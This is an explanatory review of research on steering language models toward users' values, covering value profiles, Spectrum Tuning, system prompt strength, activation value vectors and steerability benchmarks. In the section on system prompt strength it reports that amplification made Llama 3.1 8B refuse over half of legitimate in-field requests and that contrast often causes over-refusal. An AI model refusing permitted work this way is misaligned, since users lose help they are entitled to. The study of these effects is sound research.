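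All these experiments measure how well a model predicts what someone would say. A steerable assistant needs to give answers that the person would endorse, and a profile that is good for prediction can be bad for this. One of the shared DICES profiles includes "Lack of awareness of subtle forms of toxicity", which may well help to predict ratings, but hardly anyone would ask an assistant to adopt it as a value. Someone who rarely marks insults as toxic may not want to receive them. If the shopkeeper's daughter has always done what her parents asked, a profile based on her past choices would probably favour tradition, but she may be asking for advice because she wants to stop.

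The evidence shows that value profiles help predict people's judgements, but not that people endorse the profiles. No rater judged the profile written about them, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the question of how well people feel represented to future work. PRISM comes closest to testing endorsement, because its participants chose between chatbot answers. The profile raised accuracy there from 56.6 to 60.4 per cent, but each figure has an error margin of almost two points. Even a clear gain would show only that the profile helped predict which answer people picked at the time.

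An assistant also has to write its answers, but profiles did not significantly improve the decoder's predictions of the reasons Habermas participants gave for their opinions. Raw examples improved those predictions, but they may have done so by revealing people's writing style. The dataset was also small, so this result is weak evidence against profiles.

Letting people revise their profiles could bring the two aims closer together. Sorensen and colleagues compare this revision to John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her principles and her particular judgements until they fit. They also warn that people may not want a system to expose their underlying values, and suggest it may be better to let them write their own profiles, for example through an interview.

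### What instruction tuning does to in-context steerability

A profile in any form is useful only if the model can use information in the prompt to override its default predictions. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) call this ability in-context steerability and distinguish it from using examples to bring out a skill the model already has. Translation examples show the model which task to do, and the correct translation doesn't depend on who supplied them, but examples of one person's opinions have to change the answer itself.

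The study compared pretrained versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 with their developers' instruction-tuned versions. Each prompt contained a task description and several examples from one source, often a single person's answers, and the model had to predict the next answer. The researchers tried three prompt formats for the instruction-tuned models and reported the best.

Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in seven. Two of those seven involved predicting someone's preferences between chatbot answers, which is close to what post-training optimises. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability in the same format, instruction tuning raised accuracy in eight of 24 comparisons and lowered it in two. The drop in accuracy therefore seems specific to tasks where the examples should change the model's expectations.

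The results for individual answers to the World Values Survey show what kind of damage this is.

| Model | Pretrained: loss / accuracy | Instruction-tuned: loss / accuracy | Spectrum-tuned: loss / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.50 / 42.1% | 4.10 / 40.4% | 1.36 / 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 1.74 / 41.1% | 4.35 / 40.6% | 1.48 / 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.57 / 41.6% | 1.76 / 39.4% | 1.42 / 41.7% |

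With instruction tuning, Gemma's accuracy fell by less than two points, but its loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. The typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer therefore fell from 22 per cent to less than 2 per cent, because the instruction-tuned model was far too confident when it was wrong. This matters less when a user wants a single answer than when an agent has to decide whether it predicts her preferences well enough to act without asking.

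The earlier value-profile experiments gave similar results. When Gemma 2 used profiles without any training on the dataset, the instruction-tuned version was more accurate than the pretrained version on five of six datasets, but the pretrained version had lower loss on four. So although instruction tuning distorts the probabilities, it doesn't always make a model worse at picking the answer that fits a written profile.

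Sorensen and colleagues suggest three possible causes but did not test them. Post-training may create expectations too strong for examples to shift, it may focus too much on tasks with one right answer, or the models may have overfitted to particular benchmarks.

### Training on many people's answers

Spectrum Tuning goes back to the pretrained model and trains it on tasks that have many acceptable answers. The data come from more than 40 sources and include survey answers, chat preferences, poems in a given form and random draws from numerical distributions. Much of the data consists of series of judgements, with each series made by one person.

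Each training text contains a description of the task followed by examples from the same source in random order. The model learns to predict only the outputs, such as a person's answers, and not the description or the questions. For the first answer it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that people might plausibly say. By the tenth answer it can use the previous nine to adjust to that person and reduce its loss. A fifth of the texts omit the description and skip the first answer, so the model has to work from examples alone. Training makes a single pass through the data, which helps keep the probabilities calibrated.

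On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, the spectrum-tuned models had lower loss than the pretrained ones in 14 of 15 comparisons and tied in the other. Accuracy improved in three, stayed level in ten and fell in two. One fall was large, from 42.0 to 33.4 per cent for Llama on a task about flight choices. On free text the two mostly tied. Spectrum Tuning therefore undoes most of the damage and improves the probabilities somewhat, but it doesn't make models much better at predicting what an individual will say.

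Spectrum tuning has a larger effect on the variety of answers. The researchers asked each model for 100 answers to open-ended tasks, such as generating items that meet a stated condition, with only a description in the prompt. On average, the pretrained models produced 6 distinct valid answers, the instruction-tuned models 12 and the spectrum-tuned models 37. When the target was the distribution of answers across a whole population, the spectrum-tuned models were closer to it than the pretrained models in 10 of 21 comparisons and further away in one. The instruction-tuned models were further away than the pretrained models in 20 of the 21.

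However, a spectrum-tuned model does worse than the instruction-tuned versions on general capability tests and often ignores precise requests, such as to answer in five words. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that giving the single best chat answer and covering the full range of answers may conflict so fundamentally that developers will need a separate model for each.

In one ablation, they applied Spectrum Tuning to models that had already been instruction-tuned. The average multiple-choice loss fell from 2.62 times that of the standard spectrum-tuned models to 1.08 times, so the ability to adjust to examples was evidently recoverable, at least for someone who can retrain the model.

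## Strengthening a profile without retraining: prompt contrast and value vectors

A developer who can't retrain a model can make it respond more strongly to a profile by changing its logits or its activations as it generates text. Both methods compare the model in two conditions and then amplify the difference.

### System prompt strength

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, give the example of a model told to play a six-year-old that answered 1,538 degrees Celsius when asked for the melting point of iron. They attribute this to post-training, which teaches models to be articulate and knowledgeable. They also point out that a system prompt can describe a child but has no setting for how firmly the model stays in character.

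Their method, system prompt strength, adds such a setting. At each token, the developer runs the model twice on the same conversation, once with the profile as the system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". This gives two sets of logits, $z_{\text{sys}}$ and $z_{\text{def}}$. The model then picks the next token from the probabilities

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\text{sys}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{sys}}-z_{\text{def}})\big).$$

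With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary generation under the profile, and a larger $\alpha$ exaggerates whatever the profile changed.

In the earlier example of the answer to the shopkeeper's daughter, a profile that favours tradition gives logits of 2.0 for "stay" and 2.5 for "leave", while the default prompt gives 0.5 and 3.0. The profile raises the probability of "stay" from 8 to 38 per cent, but "leave" is still more likely. At $\alpha=1$ the combined logits are 3.5 and 2.0, and the probability of "stay" rises to 82 per cent. At $\alpha=2$ it reaches 97 per cent.

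The same rule can be written with probabilities:

$$p_\alpha(\text{token})\;\propto\;p_{\text{sys}}(\text{token})\left(\frac{p_{\text{sys}}(\text{token})}{p_{\text{def}}(\text{token})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Prompt contrast can make an odd word more likely than a sensible one. Suppose an odd word has a probability of 0.1 per cent under the profile and 0.001 per cent under the default, a ratio of 100. At $\alpha=2$, its score before normalisation is $0.001\times100^2=10$. A sensible word with a probability of 50 per cent under both prompts scores 0.5, so the odd word is 20 times as likely as the sensible one.

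The method is a form of contrastive decoding, which originally subtracted a weak model's predictions from a strong model's to avoid generic text. This method takes both sets of predictions from one model. The formula also matches the multi-objective decoding of Shi and colleagues, where coefficients of 5 and −4 correspond to $\alpha=4$. However, they combined two separately tuned models.

### What the amplification gained and cost

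Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One of their measures is a steerability score from 0 to 1, based on how much short statements about a persona shift a model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk.

| Measure | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: steerability with one persona statement | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
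| Qwen2.5 7B: steerability with five statements | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B: precise instructions followed | 63.8% | 65.0% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B: maths accuracy when playing a weak student | 91.0% | 31.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B: maths accuracy when playing a strong student | 92.5% | 90.0% | 75.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: off-topic requests refused | 17.9% | 60.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B: legitimate requests accepted | 98.9% | 72.5% | 43.9% |

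With one persona statement, the steerability score rose in all five models, by 0.07 to 0.13 at $\alpha=2$. But in every model, five statements without amplification scored higher than one statement at $\alpha=2$. A user who can say more about herself should probably do that first, since a longer profile adds far less computation than amplification, which runs the model twice. Amplification can then raise the score a little further.

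The method is most useful for student personas. Without it, the larger Qwen model still got 91 per cent of the problems right when told to struggle with maths, which makes it useless to a trainee teacher who wants a realistic pupil. However, at $\alpha=2$ the method also makes the strong-student persona perform worse.

The last two rows come from a test in which the system prompt restricts the model to one field, such as medicine. At $\alpha=2$, Llama refused more than half of the requests within that field. Dong and colleagues write in their main results that acceptance "remains stable or even increases", but this matches only a separate experiment, in which they replaced the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, an overly helpful assistant that answers everything. In that experiment, Llama accepted 96.2 per cent of requests within its field at $\alpha=3$ and refused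 62.8 per cent of off-topic ones, but only 4.8 per cent of the off-topic requests that were written to trick it. Later in the paper, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that contrast with the default prompt often causes over-refusal.

The method amplifies every difference between the two prompts, so the choice of comparison prompt matters. If a profile asks for brief answers in Welsh that favour tradition, a comparison with "You are a helpful assistant" will exaggerate the brevity as well as the preference for tradition. A developer could ask for brevity and Welsh in both prompts, so that only the sentence about tradition differs. The formula allows this, but Dong and colleagues did not test it.

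They recommend starting with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1, and raising it when the requested behaviour conflicts with being a helpful, capable and neutral assistant. At $\alpha=2$, four of the five models followed precise instructions less well than without amplification. Because the best setting depends on how far the behaviour is from the model's defaults, $\alpha$ doesn't measure how strongly an answer expresses a value. The same setting could produce a forceful case for self-direction, which models already favour, but only a mild one for tradition.

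Amplification also made Qwen2.5 7B less sensitive to prompt wording. Across five wordings of the same instructions, its accuracy ranged from 56.8 to 63.8 per cent without amplification and from 65.0 to 68.6 per cent at $\alpha=1$.

### Building a value vector

A value vector is a steering vector for a single value. Instead of comparing a model's activations under two prompts, the usual recipe, contrastive activation addition, compares pairs of texts that share a question but end in different answers, only one of which expresses the value. The vector is the average difference in the activations $h$ over all $n$ pairs:

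$$v=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i^{+})-h(x_i^{-})\big).$$

The researcher then adds $\alpha v$ at each token during generation, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the value.

Averaging the differences keeps what the pairs have in common. Suppose activations had only two coordinates and three pairs gave the differences (3, 1), (2, −2) and (1, 1). Their average is (2, 0), so the second coordinate, which might reflect the subject of each question, cancels out. But the average also keeps anything that regularly accompanies the value. If the traditional answers in the pairs are always more formal than the others, the vector will make the model more formal as well as more traditional.

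### Prompted and default values inside the model

A model can express a value because it was prompted to or because it tends to anyway. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim et al., 2025; accepted at ICML 2026) investigates whether the model produces both kinds of expression in the same way.

Han and colleagues took 26,334 opening messages from real chats, chosen for relevance to Schwartz's ten values, and had small Qwen and Llama models answer them without a system prompt. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value. The researchers call the difference between the two groups' average activations the intrinsic vector for that value. They then repeated the procedure with system prompts that told the model it held the value, which gave a prompted vector.

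The two vectors for each value overlapped, so the researchers also isolated what was unique to each. For the prompted vector, this means subtracting its projection onto the intrinsic one:

$$v_{\text{prompt}}-\frac{v_{\text{prompt}}\cdot v_{\text{int}}}{\lVert v_{\text{int}}\rVert^2}\,v_{\text{int}}.$$

The table gives the average increase across the ten values when they added each vector to Qwen2.5 7B, tested in English.

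| Vector | Schwartz's questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free-form answers (scored 0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.86 | +1.03 |
| Prompted | +2.44 | +1.12 |
| Unique to intrinsic | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Unique to prompted | +1.31 | +0.52 |

Han and colleagues conclude that prompted vectors steer better, and that the part unique to them accounts for much of the advantage. The questionnaire results clearly support this, but in free-form answers the two kinds of vector perform nearly equally, as do their unique parts. Steering also has a smaller effect on free-form answers. The prompted vector moved the questionnaire score by about half the width of its scale, but the free-form score by only about a ninth. A questionnaire can therefore make a vector look much stronger than it would look in the advice the model writes.

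The two vectors seem to share the meaning of the value. When Han and colleagues plotted the shared directions for all ten values, the first two dimensions captured 72.5 per cent of the variation, and related values clustered together much as they do on Schwartz's circle. This result comes from one layer of one small model, and the match was judged by eye. If the pattern holds more widely, a vector for tradition will tend to raise conformity because the model represents the two values in similar ways. Subtracting the overlap, as Pan and colleagues do, might then remove part of what makes an answer traditional.

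The parts unique to each vector affect wording differently. For achievement, frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work" and "project" with the intrinsic vector. The share of distinct word pairs in the answers was 0.40 with the part unique to the intrinsic vector and 0.20 with the part unique to the prompted one. The part unique to the prompted vector also promoted foreign words for the value, such as a Korean word meaning "by oneself" for self-direction. With a prompted vector, the shopkeeper's daughter might hear more about the importance of tradition than about how to run the shop for a trial year.

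The difference between prompted and intrinsic vectors was also similar across values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.48. Han and colleagues averaged these differences into one direction and added it while the model answered the questionnaire. Adding this direction strengthened a value when the prompt told the model to hold it and weakened it when the prompt told the model not to. The direction thus appears to control how closely the model follows the prompt, much as system prompt strength does at the logits.

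*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* offers indirect evidence about teaching a model new values. The study didn't train any model toward a value, and its intrinsic vectors come from values the models already expressed by default. The conference's plain-language summary nevertheless presents the results as a comparison of training and prompting as ways to shape a model, and concludes that they are not simple substitutes.

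### Why some vectors work better than others

Han and colleagues found that steering had a strong effect on some values and a much weaker one on others. This may be partly because of how they measured the effect. For dilemmas that pitted values against each other, GPT-4o-mini judged whether the steered answer expressed the target value more than the original answer did. The original answers already expressed benevolence strongly, which left little room for steering to increase it.

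There are also differences in the vectors themselves. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, built vectors from 38 multiple-choice datasets, 26 of them about personas, for six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They defined steerability as how much the gap between the logits of the desired and undesired answers grew with each increase in steering strength. They then looked for a property of the activations that would predict it, and the best one was a signal-to-noise ratio:

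$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+)+\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}.$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, and the denominator is the sum of the two groups' variances. If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 4, the ratio is 0.5. Halving both variances doubles the ratio.

The ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability across models, layers and datasets. A developer can calculate it before steering and drop a value whose examples are too mixed. In simulated data where the researchers knew the true direction, vectors with a higher ratio also pointed closer to that direction. So a value may be hard to steer toward partly because its examples are too noisy to reveal its direction, and better examples might help. The correlation leaves about 40 per cent of the variation in steerability unexplained.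 Bhattarai and Alhanai tested only multiple-choice answers, so a vector that scores well by their measure could still damage the model's prose.

A large effect doesn't prove that the vector represents the intended trait. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) built a vector to make Qwen3 14B less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear). They compared it with control vectors, scaling every vector to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount. The real vector shifted the gap between the two answers' logits by an average of 4.23, more than any of 320 random directions did.

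For a harder comparison, the researchers made 320 more controls from the same pairs of texts but randomly flipped the sign of each pair's difference, which should remove the meaning. Four of these controls did better than the real vector, so it failed the strict test the researchers had set in advance. But many of the controls kept some of the meaning. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector, and the four that beat it were all above 0.80. The failed test is therefore only weak evidence against the vector. Beating random directions isn't strong evidence for it either, because a random direction in thousands of dimensions is nearly always unrelated to the behaviour.

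The vector also moved the model in the wrong direction by 1.5 or more on at least seven of the 128 test questions, which the average does not show.

### Damage to relevance and fluency

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares 23 steering methods on two small Gemma 2 models. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed a target concept, its relevance to the request, and its fluency. The table gives changes from the unsteered two-billion-parameter model, first for English, then averaged over four other languages.

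| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added parameters | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| Learned vector with a gate | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The simple difference of averages achieved about a third of the gain from prompting and damaged fluency much more. The learned vector did much better on the concept but worse on relevance. Its gate adjusts the strength of the push at each token. This seems sensible, since a constant push toward tradition applies as strongly to a sentence about notice periods as to the recommendation itself.

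Yang and colleagues also combined eleven kinds of side effect, including lost knowledge and social bias, into one score. No activation method expressed the concepts more clearly than the best prompting baseline without causing more side effects. This result depends on weighting all eleven measures equally.

The concepts came from a list of features that researchers had found inside Gemma models, so few of them are likely to be values. The difference of averages was computed from only 72 pairs of answers per concept, far fewer than the thousands used for the vectors in Han and colleagues' study. But this method kept a relatively large share of its effect with just a few examples, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain all of its weakness.

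Adding a value vector at low strength sometimes improved results on unrelated measures, and reversing the vector removed or reversed the improvement. At least some side effects therefore arise from the model's links between the target concept and other behaviour, such as its apparent link between tradition and conformity, rather than from general damage to the network.

### Directions that detect a trait and directions that steer it

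Researchers often train a classifier, called a probe, to detect a trait from a model's activations, but the probe's direction can work poorly for steering. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) explains why. A good detector gives weight to coordinates that vary little within each group, even if the groups' averages are not far apart there. In the standard textbook case, its direction is $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $v$ is the difference between the groups' averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the groups.

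Suppose the average difference $v$ is (2, 1) and the within-group variances are 4 and 0.25. The detector's direction is then (0.5, 4), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate. If the model's behaviour follows the average difference, a push along the detector's direction has 55 per cent of the effect of a push of the same length along $v$.

Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions in three models, from the detector's direction to the average difference, and compared how well they steered when their side effects on neutral text were equal. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the average difference. For positive sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the average difference, though a direction between the two steered better than either. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction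 for steering was closer to the average difference than the best direction for detection was. They did not test any Schwartz values, but a developer who finds a reliable detector for tradition should check its steering effect before steering with it.

A probe can still help decide where to steer. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) trained probes to find the 256 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B that best distinguished liberal from conservative text. (Attention heads are the parts of each layer that combine information from different tokens.) The researchers steered those heads using differences between average activations. Steering worked in both the liberal and conservative directions on a test with 62 political statements, and vectors built from English text also shifted answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

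Outside English, though, the model gave many more refusals and irrelevant answers, almost none of which a developer would have seen by checking the vectors only in English. At a steering strength of 25, steering toward liberal views raised the average number of unusable answers in Turkish from 0.6 to 32.8, while steering toward conservative views lowered it to 0.1. In Romanian, conservative steering did more harm, with 25.6 unusable answers compared with 4.5 for liberal steering.

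### Access, cost and precision

| | Profile in the system prompt | System prompt strength | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | System prompt | Logits for the whole vocabulary | Activations while the model runs |
| Preparation | Write the profile | Write the profile and a comparison prompt | Collect contrasting answers, choose a layer and a strength |
| Extra computation per token | Little | About double | Almost none |
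| Control over strength | Wording only | One number for everything that differs between the prompts | One number per value |

Dong and colleagues argue against activation steering because it needs access to the model's internals, lacks standard tools and often generalises poorly. The first objection is fairly weak, since their own method, system prompt strength, needs the complete logits and they too tested only open models. A developer who runs such a model can usually read its activations as well. Still, their method is easier to set up, because a new profile needs only new text, while a new vector needs examples and a search for the right layer and strength.

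Once built, a vector takes few resources to use. For Qwen2.5 7B, it is a list of 3,584 numbers, about seven kilobytes at two bytes each. Different users of the same model can have different vectors, and each value can have its own strength, although overlapping directions interfere with one another. Like preference weights, a vector can't express a condition. Amplifying a written profile that contains a condition might make the model follow the condition more closely, but none of these studies tested conditional profiles.

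A given strength setting does not produce a known amount of a value in either method. Dong and colleagues found that the best $\alpha$ depended on the task. Han and colleagues raised theirs until the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped by almost five points, which limits the damage to the model but does not guarantee how traditional its answers will be. A developer would have to calibrate the setting separately for each value and each model.

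One method's effect may also outlast the other's in a long conversation. If the system prompt's influence on the logits fades, prompt contrast has less difference to amplify, while steering with a value vector still adds the same vector at every token. Most of the tests here scored single answers, so they can't show whether either effect would last even ten turns.

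## The prompt steerability benchmark: measuring how far a prompt moves a model

A developer who wants to calibrate a steering method needs to know how far it moves a model. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues at IBM Research built a benchmark that measures this for the simplest method, a profile in the system prompt. They described it in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) and presented it at the NAACL conference in 2025. Dong and colleagues used a very similar steerability score to test system prompt strength.

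### Steering statements and profiling questions

The benchmark covers 32 persona dimensions, including agreeableness, political liberalism and appetite for risk. For each one, it uses 600 short first-person statements from an Anthropic dataset, 300 that express the trait and 300 that express its opposite.

The benchmark sets aside 100 statements in each direction for steering and uses the rest as profiling questions, which ask the model whether it would say a given statement. The system prompt lists $k$ of the steering statements as principles the model abides by. For example, a prompt that steers toward conscientiousness might include a principle about doing a thorough job, and a question might ask whether the model would say that it takes "a haphazard approach to tasks". The questions come from both directions, which helps offset any general preference for saying yes.

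The benchmark records whichever of "yes" and "no" the model assigns the higher probability, so a slight preference counts as much as near-certainty. It summarises the answers as a beta distribution over the probability that the model takes the positive side of the dimension, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A yes to a positive statement or a no to a negative one increases $\alpha$, and the other answers increase $\beta$. Each increase is $2(c-0.5)$, where $c$ is the dataset's confidence score, from 0.5 to 1, for the statement's label.

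This procedure gives a base profile $p$ without steering, and steered profiles $p_k^+$ and $p_k^-$ with $k$ statements in one direction or the other. Two imaginary profiles mark the ends of the scale: $\hat p^+$, where every answer is positive, and $\hat p^-$, where every answer is negative. The steerability indices are

$$\gamma_k^{+}=\frac{W(p,\hat p^{+})-W(p_k^{+},\hat p^{+})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})},\qquad
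\gamma_k^{-}=\frac{W(p,\hat p^{-})-W(p_k^{-},\hat p^{-})}{W(\hat p^{+},\hat p^{-})}.$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. An index of 0 means the prompt had no effect, and a negative index means it moved the model in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Suppose a tradition dimension has 18 questions with fully reliable labels, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both start at 1. Without steering, the model takes the traditional side 13 times, so $\alpha=14$, $\beta=6$ and the curve's average is $14/20=0.70$. The two ends of the scale have averages of 0.95 and 0.05. Because $\alpha+\beta=20$ for all these curves, the distance between any two is the difference between their averages.

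With one traditional principle in the prompt, the model takes the traditional side 16 times and the average rises to 0.85. With one principle that rejects tradition, it does so only 4 times and the average falls to 0.25. The indices are

$$\gamma_1^{+}=\frac{0.25-0.10}{0.90}=0.17,\qquad \gamma_1^{-}=\frac{0.65-0.20}{0.90}=0.50.$$

The model scores three times as steerable away from tradition as toward it, mostly because it started nearer the traditional end of the scale. It covered 60 per cent of the distance available in the traditional direction and 69 per cent in the other. Miehling and colleagues describe the indices as relative to a model's capacity for steering, but the formula divides by the length of the whole scale, so from this starting point no prompt could have given the model a $\gamma^+$ above 0.28.

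### Six models and their steerability curves

The table shows the average movement with a single steering statement.

| Model | Personality, toward the trait | Personality, away from the trait | Ethics, toward the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Granite 7B | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Granite 13B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
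| Phi-3 Medium | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

Every model moved further away from the personality traits than toward them. Miehling and colleagues conclude that models resist steering along some dimensions and in some directions, but much of the asymmetry may simply come from high baselines. In their figures, Llama 3 8B started at 0.98 on agreeableness and 0.97 on openness, so it could hardly move up. Its baseline averages 0.75 over all 32 dimensions, which leaves about a quarter of the scale above it and three quarters below. Across personality, politics, ethics and risk, its average indices were 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward. The two averages don't cover exactly the same dimensions, but one statement in the prompt seems to have moved the model most of the available distance in both directions. The ethics figures may be higher because that group includes positions such as moral nihilism, where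 the model started at 0.21.

Granite 7B really does seem hard to steer. Its baseline averages 0.68, yet it moved only 0.05 upward and 0.16 downward.

Steerability curves plot the indices against the number of statements. More statements usually moved a model further. The curves of more capable models rose higher and levelled off sooner, perhaps because these models could infer the persona from fewer examples. Some of Phi-3 Medium's curves fell as statements were added. Miehling and colleagues suggest that the cause might be a defence against jailbreaks, which can also fill a prompt with examples of unwanted behaviour.

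Forcing a yes-or-no answer can also give a model a persona it doesn't show in free text. When asked whether it often started arguments, the unsteered Llama 3 8B replied that it was an AI assistant without personal interactions. After the researchers added one principle about ignoring other people's needs, it said it loved to "stir the pot". The change matches the direction of the indices, but it is only one example.

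### OpinionQA and the spread of opinion within a group

The benchmark gives its highest score to a model that takes the same side on every question, although real groups are never that uniform. In an earlier study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) instead judged models by how closely they matched the actual distribution of a group's answers. They built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in Pew Research surveys. For the steering test, they asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs to answer 500 contentious questions on behalf of 22 American groups, such as Republicans or Jewish people.

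The prompt named the group in one of three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, the score is

$$1-\frac{W(D_{\text{model}},D_{\text{group}})}{N-1},$$

where each $D$ is a distribution over the answers and 1 means a perfect match. Suppose that 40 per cent of a group worry about something "a great deal", 30 per cent "a fair amount", 20 per cent "not much" and 10 per cent "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" scores 0.73. If the prompt makes it switch entirely to the group's most common answer, "a great deal", its score falls to 0.67. Miehling and colleagues' indices would reward that switch.

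Prompting moved most of the models somewhat closer to the groups' real answers. The gain was often similar for every group, so a model still represented some groups better than others. Even these modest gains are larger than a user should expect, because the score for each question uses whichever of the three prompts came closest to the group's real answers, and a user can't know which prompt that will be.

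All nine models are now obsolete, but a problem with one of them, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, may also affect newer models. It typically assigned more than 99 per cent of its probability to a single answer. On contentious topics, it tended to match the most common view among liberals and moderates without reflecting the disagreement within those groups.

### Moving as asked and missing the target

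Miehling and colleagues' benchmark measures only the dimension being steered, because each statement is labeled for only one dimension. A model that becomes more traditional and also much more deferential therefore scores the same as one that becomes only more traditional. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) asked models to rewrite texts and scored four attributes at once, each from 0 to 1: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Fixed formulas calculate all four scores, so errors by a judge model can't affect them.

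Each text is then a point in a space of goals. Call the original $z_0$, the requested result $z^*$ and the actual result $\hat z$. The steering error is the straight-line distance $\lVert z^*-\hat z\rVert$. With $u$ as the direction from $z_0$ to $z^*$ (a vector of length 1), the error splits into two parts:

$$\text{miscalibration}=\frac{|u\cdot(z^*-\hat z)|}{\lVert z^*-z_0\rVert},\qquad
\text{orthogonality}=\frac{\lVert(\hat z-z_0)-[u\cdot(\hat z-z_0)]\,u\rVert}{\lVert\hat z-z_0\rVert}.$$

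Miscalibration measures how far the model undershoots or overshoots in the requested direction, as a share of the change requested. Orthogonality measures side effects, or movement in directions that weren't requested, as a share of the model's actual movement.

The same measures could apply to values. Suppose the default advice to the shopkeeper's daughter scores 0.3 on tradition and 0.3 on conformity. She asks for tradition at 0.7 and no change in conformity, and the model might give any of these answers:

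| Answer | Tradition | Conformity | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Answer A moves exactly as far toward tradition as she asked, and B moves only halfway, but A ends up further from her target because it differs more on other values. A test that measured only tradition would rate A as perfect. Displacement (how far a model moves) and proximity (how close it ends up to the target) can therefore rank the same answers differently.

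Chang and colleagues' main test used 64 texts with 32 goals each, and every goal changed three attributes. The prompts expressed amounts in words such as "slightly" and "much", and the scoring grouped results into matching bands. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for results chosen at random. Its median orthogonality, the sine of the angle between the requested movement and the actual one, was 0.718, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

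Larger models were better at judging how much to change a text. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects stayed high, however, and many came from patterns in ordinary prose, where difficult texts tend to be formal. Llama 3.3 70B had a median error of 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions.

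More detailed prompts reduced miscalibration more than they reduced side effects. Keeping the best of four rewrites from Llama 3.1 8B lowered the median error to 0.404, below the 0.429 that GPT-4.1 achieved with one attempt. The smaller model can therefore produce good rewrites, but each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031. Choosing the best attempt also requires a reliable score, which is easy to get for word count but much harder for a value like tradition.

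The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B with reinforcement learning to reduce its steering error on difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119. Nearly all the gain came from better calibration, while side effects, measured by orthogonality, rose slightly from 0.147 to 0.160. The original model had fewer side effects partly because it copied the source text unchanged in 13 per cent of cases.

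After training, requests to change the two attributes in opposite directions no longer caused more side effects than requests to change them together. This was mainly because average orthogonality on the easier requests, those to change them together, rose from 0.216 to 0.322. On the opposed requests it barely fell, from 0.330 to 0.317. Chang and colleagues also report that training separated the two attributes, which is a generous interpretation of these results.

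Difficulty and formality have separate formulas, so a text can in principle change on one and not the other. Neighbouring values such as tradition and conformity may be harder to change separately. Measuring values in a text also requires a judge, and Kim and colleagues found that judge models scoring the same text from −10 to 10 could disagree about whether it supported or opposed a value.

### What a value questionnaire can establish

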